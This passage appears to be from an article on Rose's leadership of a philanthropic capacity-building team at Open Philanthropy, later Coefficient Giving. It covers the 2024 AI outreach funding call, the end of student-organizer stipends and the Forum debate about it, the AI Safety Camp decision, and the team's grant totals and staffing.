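Zabel stayed at Open Philanthropy, which described her in April 2024 as overseeing its biosecurity team. According to Coefficient Giving, she now runs Short Timelines Special Projects, a team that starts projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon. Transformative AI means AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. The team was still new in November 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*.

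It is unclear when Rose's interim appointment became permanent. By January 2025 he was introducing himself on the Forum as the team's leader, without calling the role interim. Open Philanthropy also described him as the leader, again without calling the role interim, in *Program Associate/Senior Program Associate*, a notice for a job on his team that closed to applications that June.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 team page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, still listed Rose as a program officer, although he already led the team. Stern, who did not lead it, had the same title. By June 2026 Rose was a program director. His Forum profile still gave the lower title in March 2026, but it also used the funder's old name, so he had probably not updated it. George Rosenfeld, a deputy director who joined in March 2024, oversees Rose's team and the technical AI safety team, according to Coefficient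 Giving's *George Rosenfeld*. Rosenfeld was previously chief of staff at Effective Ventures UK.

### The August 2024 funding calls

Six months after Rose took over, the team replaced its 2021 call for outreach proposals with two new ones. One covered programs and events on global catastrophic risks, EA and other topics. The other covered only AI, and Rose and Bergal presented it on the Forum on behalf of the team in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*.

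They wanted projects that would bring new people into work on the dangers of AI, support those already doing it, or improve public discussion of what AI might do. Their examples of past grants were BlueDot's online courses, ML4Good's short training camps in Europe, and MATS, a research and teaching program in Berkeley. They thought technical research might be less neglected than other subjects, such as security at the leading AI companies and compute governance (control over the computing power used for AI).

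Rose and Bergal also made up example projects to show applicants how broad the call was. These included a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, a meeting between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, and a documentary with good arguments on both sides about whether powerful AI systems might scheme against people. Two years earlier, Rose's examples of outreach had been mostly about spreading EA ideas. In the 2024 call, the words "effective altruism" appear only in the title of the other program.

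The call was not meant for research itself. A university laboratory was unlikely to get general support for its experiments, but it could apply for money to run a training program or an event. Rose and Bergal said the distinction could be unclear and told anyone in doubt to apply. They expected to make most decisions within eight weeks.

### Student groups

The decision Rose has explained most fully as team lead concerns funding for university groups. Since mid-2022, the team had supported many of these groups through its University Group Organizer Fellowship, which paid organizers for their time and covered expenses such as posters, food and retreats. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) announced on December 10 that at the end of the year the team would stop taking applications from EA groups, which could apply to CEA instead, and would stop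 offering stipends to student organizers of any kind of group.

Most of the program's other money went to AI safety groups, and they could still apply for expenses. After a correction that Rose made in January 2025, the position for new applicants was as follows:

| Type of support | EA groups | AI safety and other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group expenses | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| Stipends for undergraduate organizers | Neither funder | Neither funder |
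| Stipends for graduate student organizers | Neither funder | Open Philanthropy |
| Full-time organizers | CEA, with no standard application | Open Philanthropy, for non-students |

Rose gave practical reasons for passing the EA groups to CEA. His team was funding more kinds of work than in 2022, and funding student groups well took a lot of attention. CEA had run a similar program before 2022, and it already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew much more about how the groups were doing. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program but was not set up to be an excellent one.

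He also mentioned that Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the funder's grants, wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that took less energy, though he described the connection as indirect. Good Ventures had withdrawn entirely from some fields, such as research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, but Rose said student EA groups were not one of them.

Rose found the decision on stipends harder. His team had surveyed organizers it funded, and on average they said the money made them more motivated and effective and led them to work longer hours. A few could not have organized a group without it. But the organizers also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, or said they avoided mentioning their pay. Rose noted that student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates. Organizers already had to explain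 some unusual ideas about AI or doing good, and he did not want them to defend their pay as well. He called this "spending weirdness points wisely" and referred readers to an earlier essay by Rosenfeld about how often conversations about EA had turned into arguments over its spending.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected that Open Philanthropy would waste money if it chose less effective grants to look frugal. He thought organizers would now have to explain why a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had given up a cost-effective practice because people found it strange. Another reader, JWS, advised people to read Habryka's comments in light of a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures.

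Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Habryka's argument was circular. He said that if stipends put people off, they are less cost-effective, so a funder that takes this into account is still following cost-effectiveness. Habryka answered that the students Open Philanthropy feared alienating were the same ones the clubs hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness, so the policy relied on those students not understanding it. Stein-Perlman's argument is stronger, because a student group exists largely to attract people and can't do so if they dislike how it operates. Habryka's worry about awkward explanations also seems exaggerated, since few students will ask why a club's organizer is a volunteer.

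A reader, David T, pointed out that Rose had shown only that paid organizers did more, not that the extra work was worth the money. Open Philanthropy's rate for undergraduates in the United States was about $21 to $27 an hour. At $24 an hour, someone working ten hours a week for 30 weeks would cost $7,200. That would be a bargain if the extra hours led one more able person into a useful career, but poor value if the organizer would have done nearly as much unpaid. Rose did not publish figures that would settle this.

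The best objection came from a reader, Jason, who wanted Open Philanthropy to keep stipends for students in financial need and pay them no more than a typical campus job. Organizing a group helps people get jobs in EA, so unpaid roles favor students whose families can support them. Jason's proposal would have kept stipends for the students most likely to stop organizing without them, and would have been easier to defend to other students. Rose did not discuss this option in his post, and he did not reply to Jason or to the other objections.

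CEA did not take on paying part-time organizers. It said that it saw the same drawbacks as Rose and lacked the capacity, but would look into whether to do so later. One organizer replied that she ran her group alone and that her Open Philanthropy grant had been the most important thing in getting it started. Another reader suspected that few organizers were in that position, but nobody in the discussion had figures.

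Rose commented only once under his own post, in January 2025, when he restored the stipends for graduate students who organized groups outside EA. He said he had overlooked how they differ from undergraduates. He thought paying them was less unusual and that their time was, on average, more valuable in other uses. The second reason also applies to an undergraduate who would have to give up a paid job to run a group, which is much the same as Jason's point.

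Later, before it changed its name in November 2025, Open Philanthropy closed the whole program and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that supports their organizers. Open Philanthropy had not previously seen a clear candidate to take them on. The decision follows the same reasoning as the decision to end part-time translation grants in 2023.

Rose said that the December changes did not mean he valued student groups less, and his team's research supports valuing them. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that a quarter of respondents to the 2023 survey listed a university group among their four main influences, more than listed anything else.

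### AI Safety Camp

In 2025 Rose also responded to a theory about why Open Philanthropy had turned down AI Safety Camp, which organizes people into teams to work on AI safety projects. A Forum writer had argued that funding the camp would be "political suicide" because one of its leaders held such controversial public positions, and that Open Philanthropy could not even "get away with" funding university clubs.

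Rose replied that he had evaluated the camp for funding. He denied that its leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had been a factor, and said the team had made its decision before the post the writer cited as evidence. More generally, he thought his team was "quite unlikely" to treat involvement in protests, on its own, as a significant factor when considering a program that trains people for AI safety.

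Rose's denial is clear, but he did not give the real reason for the refusal. His general statement is narrower than the denial, because it leaves open how much protests might count alongside other concerns. The writer's suspicion was understandable, since Rose had just ended student stipends partly because of how they looked. But the stipends affected how students saw the groups trying to recruit them, while the writer was suggesting that Open Philanthropy wanted to protect itself.

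### The team's place in the funder's AI work

By mid-2025, Open Philanthropy was presenting capacity building as one of three parts of its AI program. According to its job notice, Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance and policy, Peter Favaloro led technical AI safety, and Rose led capacity building and supported the other two. New hires on Rose's team might spend some of their time on Muehlhauser's or Favaloro's grants and could move to their teams later.

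Open Philanthropy wanted candidates who could argue convincingly about AI safety and explain why experts disagreed, but they did not need to know how to reproduce a technical paper. Within about a year, a program associate could expect to be responsible for more than $10 million in grants a year. Rose's own work as a program associate had centered on the EA community.

In November 2025, Coefficient Giving listed capacity building as a separate team alongside its AI work. The following spring, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a notice for a large hiring round, placed the team under AI again. The difference may not mean much, because the team has kept some work outside AI. The 2026 notice gives its purpose as strengthening the fields working on transformative AI and the wider community concerned with global catastrophic risks. The team helps people prepare for careers in AI and biosecurity,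 and often assists other teams with their grants.

In March 2026, Bergal wrote that the team was mostly focused on AI. It had 11 staff, about a third of the people making AI grants at Coefficient Giving. The team gave more than $150 million in 2025, about two and a half times what it committed in 2021. The other two AI teams gave similar amounts. Muehlhauser's gave more than $140 million in 2025, and Favaloro's was giving about $150 million a year. The largest recipients of grants from Bergal and Rose's team included MATS, CEA, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley.

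Bergal was giving her own opinion, though she believed many colleagues shared it. She argued that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety can almost double the good they do. Her argument depends on how much the persuader's own research would have achieved and on whether people's careers are easy to influence. For the second point, she relied on the 2023 survey, in which 60% of respondents said that one of their top four influences was a program or organization the team was funding.

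The figure is impressive, but like the 2020 results, it comes mostly from success stories. Bergal also acknowledged that she had no rigorous way to compare recruitment with research. She had once thought capacity building was several times, perhaps ten times, more effective than technical AI safety grants, but by 2026 she thought the opportunities in technical work had improved considerably.

### Grant totals and the shortage of staff

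Coefficient Giving has published two very different totals for grants in Rose's field. Its 2025 team page lists more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. In 2026, the page for its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund listed more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, and Rose was the only team member named there. The totals probably differ because the fund covers only work outside the separate AI and biosecurity funds, whereas the older total also included the team's grants in those two areas.

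This doesn't explain everything, because the average grant is about $350,000 on the older page and $1.6 million on the newer one. The fund's total must leave out many small grants or include large ones that the earlier total did not. Neither figure measures Rose's own grantmaking, and the older total includes years when Zabel led the team.

Rose's team belongs to a much larger division that includes biosecurity and all the AI teams. Coefficient Giving expected the division to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026, up from more than $500 million in 2025. In its Forum notice for the hiring round, Coefficient Giving said its biggest bottleneck was "people, not funding", and that it had more promising opportunities than its staff could evaluate. It was looking for at least ten people across five teams, including Rose's. Each grantmaker was already responsible for more than $10 million a year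 on average, and many had directed far more in their first year.

Zabel had already described the same staff shortage in 2022, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from a hiring notice, where an employer would naturally stress the need for new staff. Coefficient Giving now wanted its grantmakers to spend more time designing projects and finding founders for them, which adds to the work. The notice lists the leaders of the other four teams but not the leader of the capacity-building team. Rose's staff page still listed him as the team's leader in June 2026, after applications had closed.
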